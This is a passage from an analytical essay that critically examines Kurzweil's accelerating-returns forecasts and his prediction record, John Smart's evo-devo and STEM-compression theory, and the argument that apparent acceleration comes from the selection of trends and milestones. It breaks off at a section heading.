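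In 2001 Kurzweil thought it obvious that three-dimensional circuits would come next, and he suggested carbon nanotubes as one way to build them. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers, but processors are still silicon and mostly flat. When clock speeds stalled, silicon chips doing more specialized work in parallel took over.

### When no successor arrives

The change from vacuum tubes to transistors is the clearest case for premise 3. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, says that research pressure for a new technology grew in the 1950s because engineers could no longer make tubes smaller and cheaper. But the transistor already existed by then. Bell Labs had built the first one in 1947, while looking for better amplifiers and switches for the telephone network. Research pressure can lead to funding for developing an idea, but it cannot ensure that there is a good idea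 to develop.

In passenger aircraft, jets replaced piston engines as these approached their limits, but supersonic aircraft did not then replace subsonic jets. The piston-engined Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 330 km/h, and by 1958 the Boeing 707, a jet, was cruising at more than 900 km/h. If speeds had kept rising at the same percentage rate, airliners would now fly at about 20,000 km/h. Concorde flew at more than 2,100 km/h from 1976, but airlines retired it in 2003 without a replacement, and today's airliners fly at about the same speed as the 707.

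No one would have predicted this from either of the first two premises. Aircraft designers used the products of earlier stages, including better engines and computers, and governments put large sums into supersonic flight. Kurzweil answered in 2010 that his law covers only information technologies. His example of a technology outside the law was men's shavers, which had gone from one blade to two to four without leading anyone to expect eight. He argued that information technologies keep overcoming their limits because computing, storing or sending a bit takes vanishingly few resources.

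That reason does separate the two cases. An aircraft has to push its passengers through the air, and drag rises roughly with the square of speed, and more steeply near the speed of sound. A bit doesn't have to be any particular size, so engineers can keep making it smaller until they reach physical limits, which Kurzweil expects to happen late this century. But in 2001 he had said that the law "applies to all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process". The narrower version is more defensible because it depends much more on the distance to a physical limit than on the idea that evolution speeds itself up.

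Even the narrower version has exceptions. Clock speed, one measure of information technology, stalled two decades ago. Adding processors makes up for this only in work that programmers can split across them.

Kurzweil's claim that a field comes under the law once it becomes an information technology does not help much either. In 2010 he said that medicine had just become one, because people could read genes and design treatments on computers. In 2001 he had forecast that within ten years medical progress would add more than a year to human life expectancy every year. He put the annual gain at the time at almost half a year. Luu gives the actual figures as 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with no sign of acceleration. Patients did not live correspondingly longer even though reading a genome became far cheaper.

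### From computing power to intelligence

Kurzweil estimates the capacity of a brain by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. This gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he expected to cost $1,000 by about 2023. He says even large errors in the estimate would move the date by relatively few years. By his formula, an estimate a thousand times too low would delay the date by about eight years, but at one doubling every 18 months the delay would be 15 years.

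Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach brain capacity by 2010. IBM's Sequoia did so in 2012, but no machine of that period came close to human intelligence. This does not refute Kurzweil, who had written that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", but it means that premise 5 needs a separate argument about software.

He found scanning the brain and copying its design the most compelling route to that software. In 2010 he reported that the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland expected to simulate the entire human neocortex by 2018, and he expected a full simulation of the brain around 2029. The project never came close to simulating the neocortex. The essay also mentions another route, in which computers learn to read in the 2010s and then work through all of the world's literature. This is much closer to how developers built today's language models, by training them on huge collections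 of text.

Kurzweil's case for machines going beyond human level is simpler. A person has to learn French from the beginning, whereas one computer can copy what another has learned. Machines also calculate faster and remember more reliably. These advantages make it unlikely that machines would stop at human level, but they do not determine how far or how fast machines would go beyond it.

### How the predictions have scored

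*The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains many predictions for 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil counted 147 for 2009 and graded them himself. He rated 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning he expected them to come true within a year or two. He rated another 17 partially correct and three wrong.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studied AI forecasts, organised an independent assessment of the 2009 predictions. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he divided them into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. One volunteer rated every statement, and the others worked through lists in random order. A second group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia, rated the predictions more harshly but followed a less careful procedure. Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions with 34 volunteers and 105 statements,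 and Slashdot reported the results in *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* Luu graded a Wikipedia list of predictions that an admirer had cited as evidence of 86% accuracy.

| Assessor | Predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers, in *Assessing Kurzweil* | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, in *Assessing Kurzweil* | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
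| 34 volunteers, in Slashdot | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% | – |

Armstrong gave his nine volunteers the full set of predictions, so Kurzweil's complaint that critics pick out his few failures cannot explain their results. Strictness about dates cannot explain much of the gap between his score and theirs either. Kurzweil's near misses account for only 8 percentage points of his score, and the volunteers also accepted any prediction that had come true by 2011.

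Most of the difference seems to come from how people read the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" and marked this correct, citing music players clipped to sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. Most readers would say that a computer in a pocket is not embedded in the jacket. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* found his record hard to score for similar reasons, giving his prediction that computers would disappear as an example. When he predicted a product without saying how common it would be, he often counted the prediction as correct if the product existed.

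Kurzweil's score also depends on how assessors divide his text into separate predictions. He predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and said that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, so Kurzweil received half marks even though nobody had built the intelligent roads. Commenters on Armstrong's results also suggested that some volunteers did not know about recent products, which would lower the score unfairly.

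Nobody can say how good 42% is without knowing how other forecasters of 1999 would have done on the same questions. Many of the predictions were specific, so guessing would probably have done worse. They were also related, so one mistake about computing could make several of them wrong. Many of the failed predictions for 2019 were about virtual reality, including a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch. Kurzweil did better with software. Several of his 2019 predictions about speech recognition and translation came true, though only shortly before that date.

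### The 2029 forecast today

In 2002 Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, made a $20,000 bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The rules require two-hour interviews. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran tests in which judges talked for five minutes with a person and a program. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a character. A program that can fool people for five minutes may still fail over two hours, but many people now think Kurzweil could win.

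The stronger forecast, that a machine will be able to do everything a person can, is still a minority view, but it has become more common. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022.

When an investor asked Kurzweil in Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity* what had led him to 2029 and 2045, he pointed to his graph of computations per dollar. Computations per dollar have grown more slowly than he predicted, but this does little to weaken the 2029 forecast. If $1,000 bought 10¹⁴ computations per second in 2023, a machine matching his estimate of the brain's capacity cost about $200,000, and AI companies spend billions. If the forecast comes true, heavy spending and new software will have made up for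 the slower improvement in hardware.

The 2045 forecast depends much more on the hardware, because it requires that $1,000 buy the capacity of all human brains combined, and it already assumes spending of a trillion dollars a year. If the capacity that $1,000 buys doubled every 18 months from its 2023 level, it would reach that point in about 2083.

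## Smart's argument from evolution and development

Kurzweil's law concerns the speed of change, but Smart thinks that change also has a direction. He explains his reasons, which come from biology, at length in "Evo Devo Universe?", his chapter in the NASA volume *Cosmos and Culture* (2009). "Evo-devo" is short for evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how organisms develop from a single cell and how that process changes as species evolve. Smart drops the hyphen when he applies the idea to societies and the universe, to distinguish his "speculative philosophy and systems theory" from the established science.

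### Twins, embryos and second Earths

Smart defines evolution as any process that creates variety and has unpredictable results, and development as any process that converges on a predictable result. Identical twins show both. They start with the same genes and usually end up with similar looks, rates of maturing and lifespans, but their fingerprints and brain wiring differ. In an embryo, many cells take partly random paths, but the embryo passes through the same stages in the same order, so someone who has watched enough embryos can predict the next stage without knowing where a particular cell will go.

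Biologists consider natural selection a central part of evolution, but Smart uses "evolution" only for variation and treats selection as a product of evolution and development together. As a result, almost any lasting trend in history could count as development.

He then applies the distinction at larger scales. Unrelated species often evolve the same design, such as the streamlined shape of fast swimmers. Following the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, Smart expects that a second Earth would again produce eyes, jointed limbs and many of the same basic body plans, although most details would differ. In societies, he thinks laws, moral codes and mutually beneficial exchange increasingly constrain people, whatever their history or geography. At the largest scale, he expects physics, chemistry, life, culture and technology to follow one another in any universe like ours.

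Smart names Richard Lenski's experiments with bacteria as an early test. In 1988 Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor. All twelve grew faster and evolved larger cells. Only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, and that took more than 30,000 generations. When Lenski's team restarted this population from frozen samples, the ability reappeared only in samples from its later generations, so it probably depended on earlier chance mutations. The experiment supports Smart's view that predictable and unpredictable change occur together, but the largest change in how any of the populations lived was unpredictable.

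Human history offers a rougher test. People in the Americas had almost no contact with the rest of the world for more than 10,000 years, yet both populations developed farming, cities, states and writing. This suggests that some stages of social development are fairly predictable, at least for humans on Earth.

Extending the idea to the whole universe is much harder. An embryo's development is predictable because it inherits instructions that selection has tested on countless earlier embryos. Swimming animals evolve similar forms because they face the same physics. Neither explains why the universe, which as far as anyone knows has existed only once, would go through a fixed series of stages. To explain this, Smart uses a theory from the physicist Lee Smolin, in which universes reproduce through black holes and pass on slightly altered physical constants. Selection would then favour universes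 with many black holes, whether or not they contained minds, so Smart adds that intelligence helps universes to reproduce.

There is no evidence for that addition, and Smart admits that little evidence supports the rest. He says models of this type "proceed more from ignorance and assumption than from knowledge". He calls his own hypothesis "a self-selected and suspicious fantasy that must be held at arms length" until someone can evaluate it more objectively.

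### STEM compression

Smart's main candidate for a universal developmental trend is STEM compression. His case for it has four parts, one for each resource that leading systems are supposed to economise on:

- **Space.** The most complex systems have appeared in ever smaller places: galaxies, then stars, planets, the thin layer of life on a planet's surface, cities and soon computers.
- **Time.** Since life began, each new kind of complexity has tended to arrive sooner than the last.
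- **Energy.** More energy flows through each gram of the leading systems, while the forces that they use to store information get weaker. Atomic nuclei depend on the strong force, molecules on chemical bonds, brains on adjustable connections between neurons, and computers on small flows of electrons.
- **Matter.** Each gram does more work. Cells fold long strands of DNA into a tiny space, and engineers keep packing more transistors onto a chip.

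The Acceleration Studies Foundation now describes the trends driving accelerating change as densification and dematerialisation. Densification means moving activity into smaller and more local spaces, such as by shrinking a transistor. Dematerialisation means using information in place of physical action, such as by testing a wing in a computer simulation instead of a wind tunnel. According to the Foundation, complexity grows ever faster because the most complex systems keep moving inwards in both ways.

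Smart extends the trend to its physical limit. The physicist Seth Lloyd has argued that a black hole would be the ultimate computer, and Smart expects advanced civilisations to shrink towards that state instead of spreading through space. He thinks we could approach the limit within hundreds of years.

The history of computing supports the claim about efficiency much better than the claim that systems shrink. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, covered about 170 square metres and used 150 kilowatts. Frontier, the world's fastest supercomputer when it was introduced in 2022, covers about 680 square metres and uses 21 megawatts. Each calculation takes a tiny fraction of the space and energy that it did on ENIAC, but Frontier covers four times the floor area and uses 140 times as much power. As computing became cheaper, people bought far more of it. STEM compression doesn't explain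 why a civilisation would stop expanding its computing and withdraw into a small space.

### Energy per gram

For numbers, Smart relies on the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who measures complexity by energy rate density. This is the usable energy that flows through each gram of a system each second. Smart's chapter lists these values from Chaisson's 2001 book, in ergs per second per gram (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule):

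| System | Energy rate density |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.5 |
| Sun | 2 |
| Early Earth | 75 |
| Plants | 900 |
| Human body | 20,000 |
| Human brain | 150,000 |
| Modern society | 500,000 |
| Intel 8080 chip (1970s) | 10 billion |
| Pentium II chip (1990s) | 100 billion |

The low figure for the Sun is correct, because its output of about 3.8 × 10³³ ergs per second is spread over a mass of 2 × 10³³ grams. A brain uses only about 20 watts, but it weighs only about 1.3 kilograms. Living things and machines both keep a strong flow of energy going through a small amount of organised matter, and the measure captures this.

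Measuring complexity by energy flow per unit of mass leaves out what the energy does. Evo-Devo Universe, a research community that Smart founded with the philosopher Clément Vidal in 2008, concedes that explosions and jet engines score highly without being complex in the relevant sense. The same problem arises among animals, because small mammals burn energy faster for their weight, so a mouse scores roughly eight times as high as a person.

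Energy rate density also conflicts with the efficiency half of STEM compression. If engineers halve the power a chip needs for the same calculations, the chip becomes more efficient, but its energy rate density falls by half.

The results also depend heavily on where one draws the boundary of a system. A laptop that weighs 1.5 kilograms and uses 30 watts scores 200,000, slightly more than a brain and less than society. The chips score much higher partly because the table leaves out the rest of the computer. The figure for society equals the world's energy use, about 18 terawatts, divided by the body weight of roughly six billion people. Including the weight of buildings, roads and machines, about 1.1 trillion tonnes, lowers society's score to about 160, well below plants.

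Smart uses these figures to make a forecast. He says that computers have about ten million times the energy rate density of human society, and that if they learned ten million times faster, they might repeat 500 million years of animal evolution in 50 years. But the table puts the Pentium II's energy rate density at only 200,000 times that of society, and learning faster by that factor would take 2,500 years. He also gets a factor of ten million by comparing the speed of light with nerve signals that travel at 150 km/h. Faster signals help, but neither signal speed nor energy use determines how fast a system learns.

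### The argument from networks

None of this yet implies that societies become safer or more closely connected. For that, Smart needs a claim about what selection preserves. Smart (2021), in *The Goodness of the Universe*, wrote that life has never been about the success of individuals or groups, and that selection has organised it "to advance network success". A network here is a set of diverse individuals and groups that depend on and respond to one another, such as an ecosystem. His argument can be set out like this:

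1. Selection preserves networks, rather than individuals, groups or species.
2. As a network becomes more complex, it gets better at regulating itself.
3. The leading networks become more complex over time.
4. Therefore, at the leading edge, intelligence, interdependence and immunity rise together.

Smart also thinks that complex networks become more ethical, and he admits that there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs".

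Life has existed for more than 3.5 billion years, while nearly all species that ever lived are extinct. But life would outlast its members even if selection never acted on the network, because a collection can be very durable just by having many members. Suppose there are 1,000 species, each with an independent 99% chance of dying out. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%.

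Selection can normally shape networks only if there are many of them and they pass on their differences to offspring. Honeybee colonies meet that condition, but life on Earth as a whole has no known rivals or offspring. The biologist Ford Doolittle has defended a looser view, in which selection can act on things that persist for different lengths of time without reproducing. Even on that view, we can learn little from a single surviving case about why it survived.

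When a reader of the 2021 essay asked for evidence, Smart pointed out that bacteria exchange genes between species and that around a tenth of the human genome comes from viruses. These facts show that the tree of life is partly a web, but not that the web as a whole benefits, because viral genes can spread while harming their hosts. Human societies fit his premise better, since they compete and copy one another's institutions. But he also says that "well-built" networks always progress, and no failure could disprove this claim if every network that fails counts as badly built.

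#### Does complexity bring stability?

Evo-Devo Universe uses the human embryo as a model for its claim about self-regulation. Miscarriage rates fall from 40% in the first week of pregnancy to 0.1% in week 42, as increasingly complex networks stabilise the fetus. The reader suspected survivorship bias, because embryos with serious defects die early, which makes the survivors look more stable.

An example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that half of 100 embryos have a fatal defect that kills 80% of those still alive each week, and that the healthy half never die. In the first week, 40 embryos die. The weekly death rate then falls to 13%, 3%, 0.6% and, in the fifth week, 0.1%, although no embryo has become more stable. Smart replied that both effects are real, but that he intuitively thinks growing complexity matters more. Chromosomal defects cause about half of early miscarriages,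 so his intuition may well be wrong.

The best-known ecological result on this question counts against Smart. In 1972 Robert May studied networks of species that interact at random. He found that such a network is almost certainly unstable when σ√(SC) is greater than 1, where S is the number of species, C is the fraction of possible pairs that interact, and σ is the typical strength of an interaction compared with how strongly each species limits its own numbers. With σ = 0.2 and one pair in ten interacting, the limit is 250 species, and adding species or connections beyond that makes the network less stable.

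Real ecosystems are not random, and many are both complex and long-lasting. May inferred that special structures keep them stable. If he was right, a network regulates itself well because of its structure, not its complexity, and whether a society does so depends on how people arrange its connections.

Even if the three premises are true, intelligence and interdependence can rise while immunity falls. In *Cosmos and Culture*, Smart himself says that cells steadily lose flexibility as they specialise. Nerve cells, among the most specialised in the body, mostly cannot replace themselves. He also says that long-mature ecosystems become brittle and more vulnerable to disease and fire. An animal is more intelligent than a mat of bacteria and its parts are more interdependent, but it dies if its heart stops, whereas the mat can lose half its cells and grow back.

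### Does evolution favour complexity?

Biologists have long disputed whether the leading networks become more complex for a reason. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accepted that the most complex organisms today are far more complex than any that lived three billion years ago, but in *Full House* (1996) he denied that evolution pushes towards complexity. He compared evolution to a drunk staggering at random beside a wall, who tends to end up further from the wall because he cannot pass through it. Similarly, life began near the lowest possible complexity, so it had room to spread only towards greater complexity, though most organisms are still bacteria.

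Suppose a lineage starts at the minimum possible complexity and becomes one step simpler or more complex with equal probability, except that it can't go below the minimum. After 100 changes, the average lineage will be about 8 steps above the minimum, and after 10,000 it will be about 80 steps above it. If there are many lineages, the most complex will be much higher than the average. The highest complexity reached keeps rising even though no lineage tends to become more complex.

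Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, proposed ways to tell such passive trends from driven ones. In a driven trend, descendants are usually more complex than their ancestors. In a passive trend, groups well above the minimum lose complexity about as often as they gain it. When McShea compared the backbones of mammals with those of their ancestors, he found no overall tendency towards greater complexity. Sarah Adamowicz and colleagues (2008) did find one in crustaceans, whose limbs became increasingly varied in form and function. Many parasites have become simpler. Driven trends seem to exist in some groups, but nobody has shown a general drive towards complexity.

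Smart claims only that a "special subset" of systems becomes more complex, so the existence of bacteria that have not changed does not refute him. But Gould's model also produces a small subset of increasingly complex lineages. To support Smart over Gould, the record would have to show complexity rising in a way that random steps cannot explain.

Acceleration might provide such evidence. If random steps stay the same size, it takes a hundred times as many to get ten times as far from the minimum, so the average rise slows down. A rise that speeds up could come from Smart's feedback, or from random steps that are larger in more complex organisms, which would require no preference for complexity.

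Smart's case is stronger for human culture. People deliberately improve what they inherit and teach the improvements to others, and Gould himself thought cultural change could therefore be directional and much faster than biological evolution. But this reason for expecting progress depends on how people learn, so it doesn't support a law that also covers galaxies and bacteria.

### A new layer and the 95/5 rule

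Smart (2026) applies the theory to AI. He says that life has repeatedly added new kinds of network: self-copying chemistry and genes, complex cells, multicellular bodies, nervous systems, and then human symbols, culture and technology. He sees self-improving AI as the next one. In his account, each network has been faster, more complex and more adaptable than the last by orders of magnitude, and the older ones have survived by reorganising around each new one. He finds this comforting, because developmental processes are "heavily constrained" and tend to become more stable.

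Smart's argument is less comforting than he suggests, since ageing and death are also predictable stages of development. In *Cosmos and Culture*, he discussed an estimate that *Homo sapiens* would disappear within a century of the arrival of postbiological intelligence. He thought a century was too short by at least a factor of ten, but he did not rule out the disappearance. He expected people to be gradually absorbed into their machines.

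Smart also says in the essay that about 95% of any healthy complex system looks unpredictable and locally controlled, while the other 5% looks predictable and controlled from the top. He uses this "95/5 rule" to argue that no government, company or AI will be able to dominate the emerging network.

In the NASA chapter, he had proposed the figure "tentatively" and said the reasons for it were unclear to him. One of his examples was the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, in which perhaps 2–3% of 13,000 genes belong to the toolkit that controls development. He treats the rest as free to vary, but many genes outside such toolkits run the cell's basic chemistry, and some of those have barely changed in a billion years.

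The percentage also depends on how we measure control. In an army, soldiers make nearly all the small decisions about where to step and when to take cover, while a few people decide whether to go to war. Control is almost entirely local if we count every decision equally, but it might be mostly central if we weight decisions by their consequences.

Smart's rule also pairs local control with unpredictability and central control with predictability, which don't always go together. A thermostat, for example, is local but predictable, and a dictator has central control but may be very unpredictable. Even the embryo, his model of top-down development, has no central controller. Its cells follow the same inherited instructions and respond to signals from their neighbours.

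Smart's own figures suggest that AI does not currently follow the rule. Citing the research organisation Epoch AI, he says that the total computing power of decentralised AI is growing twentyfold a year, against fivefold for large central systems, and that local AI will be more capable by 2031. At those rates, the ratio of local to central computing power grows fourfold a year. If computing power determines capability, local systems must therefore have only about a thousandth as much computing power as central ones in 2026. Smart could answer that AI is not yet a healthy system, but unless he can define "healthy" without referring to the ratio, no evidence could disprove the rule.

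### What could refute it

Smart offers some tests of his idea that advanced civilisations shrink out of sight. If he is right, astronomers should find some that leak weak radio signals for a short period and then go silent. He also predicts that advanced civilisations will not build beacons, because one-way messages would make the civilisations that received them more alike. A deliberate beacon, or a civilisation that had spread across a galaxy, would be strong evidence against him. The silence so far is weak evidence in his favour, because we would also expect it if there were no other civilisations.

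Smolin predicted from his theory of reproducing universes that no neutron star would be heavier than about 1.6 times the mass of the Sun, because heavier ones should collapse, which would give the universe more black holes. Astronomers have since found neutron stars of about twice the Sun's mass. This counts against Smolin's original prediction but hardly affects Smart's version, which makes the less specific prediction that the universe should produce many black holes but never the maximum.

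His claim about societies could be tested more directly. Researchers would have to choose a set of networks, a measure of complexity and a measure of recovery from harm before looking at the results. If the more complex networks recovered no better, or if the most intelligent and interdependent societies became easier to disrupt, the inference from complexity to immunity would fail. It would be harder to test whether industrial societies develop in a fixed order. The Americas developed cities and writing independently of the rest of the world, but industry began in one region and spread, so there is no second independent case of industrialization to compare.

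## The objection that the trends are selected

Kurzweil and Smart both support general theories with particular cases, such as cheaper computing and successively shorter eras. If they chose those cases for their acceleration, the cases cannot show that technology in general accelerates. Trend selection means choosing series, milestones, units or start dates in a way that makes acceleration appear. It can be unintentional, because people keep careful records of things that improve quickly and remember recent events best. Even if a thousand technologies sped up and slowed down at random, a book that graphed only the fifty that sped up most would make acceleration look general.

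Selection can enter through any of five choices:

- The milestones. A list that counts the personal computer and the World Wide Web separately, but treats all of agriculture as one event, will show events crowding together in recent times.
- The series. The price of reading a genome has collapsed, while the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell for sixty years. Both series describe progress in medicine.
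- The unit or denominator. The number of important inventions a year can rise while the number per head falls.
- The start date. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, finds that the growth of complexity slowed down for the first few billion years after the Big Bang. Only a list that starts later, or treats the early universe as a single event, shows acceleration all the way.
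- The plotting scale. Kurzweil prints one set of events twice. With an ordinary time axis, nearly everything seems to have just happened, and with a logarithmic one the same events form a straight line.

### The countdown chart

That pair of graphs, "Countdown to Singularity", comes from the opening chapter of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. The horizontal axis gives the number of years before the present when an event happened, and the vertical axis gives the time until the next event. The interval shrinks from two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

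Kurzweil says the line does not depend on his choice of events, because fifteen lists from different sources give the same result. The sources include the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan.

Only twelve of the fifteen lists in Kurzweil's chart were independent, according to *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012). Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, had collected the lists for his own research. One had no dates, so he supplied them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. A biology professor had posted one of the others online as a class assignment. Two of the fifteen lists are by Modis, from 2002 and 2003.

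Some of the dates are also wrong. In the museum's list, to which Modis added precise dates, anatomically modern humans appear 15,000 years ago, while the *Britannica* list has them 100,000 years ago. An error of that size hardly shows on a chart that covers ten orders of magnitude. A bigger problem is that all the compilers lived at about the same time, so they may share a bias that averaging their lists would not remove.

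The chart's design also restricts where the points can go. Every listed event is in the past, so an event from 50 years ago cannot be followed by a gap of 100 years. If compilers choose to include events from both the last century and the last few decades, the final gaps have to be short.

The journalist Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's countdown chart stopped about 30 years before the book appeared. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that such a plot cannot be extended because a logarithmic time axis cannot run into the future. He said the chart shows only that acceleration happened in the past, and that forecasts need an ordinary time axis, as in his chart of how quickly people adopted the telephone and television. He was right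 that the axis cannot run into the future, but Drum had extended the line only to the present, where its prediction was already wrong. If Kurzweil's reply is correct, the countdown chart cannot support a date for the singularity.

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, went further in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium). He argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same graph in 1800, it would have pointed to a singularity that year, and that every graph with two logarithmic axes does this. The claim about every graph is too strong, since evenly spaced events would give a flat line. Whether Franklin's graph would have pointed to 1800 depends on which events he chose.

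### A singularity in 1500

Suppose important events have always happened at a steady rate, but chroniclers record fewer of them the further back they look. For the year that was s years ago, they list k/s events on average. The number of events they list between a and b years ago is then k·ln(b/a). This number depends only on the ratio of b to a, so the period from 100 to 200 years ago gets as many entries as the period from 1,000 to 2,000 years ago. If k is 1.44, each doubling of the distance into the past adds about one event.

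The table shows such a list, as a chronicler would have drawn it up in 1500 and again in 2000.

| Years before the list | Date in the 1500 list | Date in the 2000 list | Years to next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 1700 BCE | 1200 BCE | 1,600 |
| 1,600 | 100 BCE | 400 | 800 |
| 800 | 700 | 1200 | 400 |
| 400 | 1100 | 1600 | 200 |
| 200 | 1300 | 1800 | 100 |
| 100 | 1400 | 1900 | 50 |
| 50 | 1450 | 1950 | 25 |

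The time to the next event is always half the time to the present, so both lists give a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. The rate of recorded events is k/(T − t), a hyperbola that reaches infinity at T, the year the list was made. The first chronicler would conclude that history was converging on 1500 and the second that it was converging on 2000, although nothing in their world had sped up.

To expose the selection problem, we would need lists that people drew up around 1500. Cutting today's list off at that date would not work, because the remaining entries would still converge on 2000. One suggestive example is the *Nuremberg Chronicle* of 1493, Hartmann Schedel's history of the world, which gives most of its pages to the age since the birth of Christ. The printer left a few pages blank for events still to come before the Last Judgement.

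In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber imagined a similar case, in which a historian in 1525 might have noted Western printing in about 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, history would converge around 1540. Schmidhuber's own list of great events has gaps that halve from 40,000 years ago onwards and converge on 2040. He warned readers that he was born in 1963, so he had a personal reason to find a pattern ending within his lifetime. He also suggested that people and history books may give equal space to periods that double in length as they go back, which is exactly the rule the table uses.

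Modis raised the same doubt about his own data. In an afterthought, he recalls someone telling him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He asks whether people a thousand years from now will know what either was, and says that fading memory alone could produce the whole pattern.

Nobody has shown that chroniclers follow the 1/s rule closely, and some of the acceleration is certainly real. Steam engines are absent from histories of the Bronze Age because they did not yet exist, and world output has grown far faster since 1800 than before. But the countdown chart adds nothing to that evidence, because its line would be straight whether change had accelerated or chroniclers had simply followed the rule.

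### An S-curve and a hyperbola from the same dates

Modis thinks the same milestones show that change is about to slow down. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, combined 302 dates from thirteen lists into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. His method has four steps:

1. Sort the dates into periods that get longer as they go back, with each period chosen to contain one cluster of events. Each cluster becomes a milestone.
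2. Define a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone.
3. Assume that all 28 are equally important. The change each one brings is then a constant divided by the gap that follows it.
4. Fit curves to these changes, using the milestone's number in place of its date.

With the constant set to 1, the industrial revolution scores 1/123, because 123 years passed before the next milestone, the cluster around modern physics, electricity and the car. That cluster scores 1/50, and the one around DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy scores 1/45. An S-curve fitted these scores slightly better than an exponential did, with a confidence level of 70% against 30%. The S-curve put the fastest change at around 1990 and the next milestone at around 2038, though Modis later gave 2033 for that milestone. He also thought the exponential was absurd, since it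 required a new milestone every six days by 2022. In his later update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he points out that the exponential predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none of them appeared.

This refutes the exponential, but the method has serious problems. The first step nearly produces the crowding by itself. If the periods lengthen steadily into the past and each contributes one milestone, any list with an event in every period will show milestones getting steadily closer together toward the present. The third step makes "change" a measure only of the gaps between dates. Because an S-curve looks like an exponential until shortly before its midpoint, the choice between the two depends almost entirely on the last few gaps.

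Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the exercise with 128 dates, 25 of them supplied by ChatGPT. He dropped everything before the domestication of fire, kept 14 milestones and counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as the latest. That is ten to fifteen years earlier than his S-curve had forecast. It also means the gap after the Internet was about 28 years, down from 45 before it, so by his measure change sped up by around 60% when it was supposed to have peaked.

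Modis kept the S-curve. The new one peaks at milestone 13.75 out of 14, and the old one at 27.89 out of 28. The next milestone is now due in about 2050. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) again says the slowdown may begin soon. Kelly's complaint that the singularity is always near applies equally to this peak.

Using an S-curve also requires choosing a ceiling, and some of Modis's ceilings were much too low. He predicted that Internet use would level off at 72% of the population in the United States and about 67% in the European Union. It now exceeds 90% in both. He expected the number of transistors per processor, around 3 billion in 2012, to increase at most eightfold. Nvidia's B200 has 208 billion, on two pieces of silicon.

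Korotayev, who applies mathematics to very long histories, fitted a hyperbola instead. In Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, the series is again Kurzweil's, from the origin of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA. His result, as given in the slides of Korotayev (2022), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, is

rate of milestones = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003

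where t is the year. R², the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, is 0.9989. This sounds overwhelming, but R² is easily high on a graph of this kind. If the points spread evenly over ten powers of ten and typically missed the line by a factor of two, R² would still be 0.99.

The exponent is almost exactly 1, the value that the forgetful chroniclers would produce. The chroniclers' singularity would fall in the year they made the list, about 2000, while Korotayev's falls in 2029. This difference is only weak evidence for a real hyperbola, because the date depends heavily on the last few gaps. On average, each of Modis's milestones is 2.2 times closer to 2000 than the one before, so a gap takes up about 55% of the time remaining. By that rule, the 50-year gap after 1900 implies a singularity in about 1990, and the 45-year gap after 1950 implies one in about 2031. *The 21st Century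 Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History* (Korotayev, 2017) gives 2004 for a different series, associated with the Russian physicist Alexander Panov.

Korotayev does not expect a singularity either. In a later version of the work, he sees no reason to expect technology to speed up by many orders of magnitude around 2029, and thinks the date more probably marks the point after which change begins to slow. So an S-curve and a hyperbola fit the same dates, and the people who fitted them both predict a slowdown that does not appear in those dates.

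### Innovation per head

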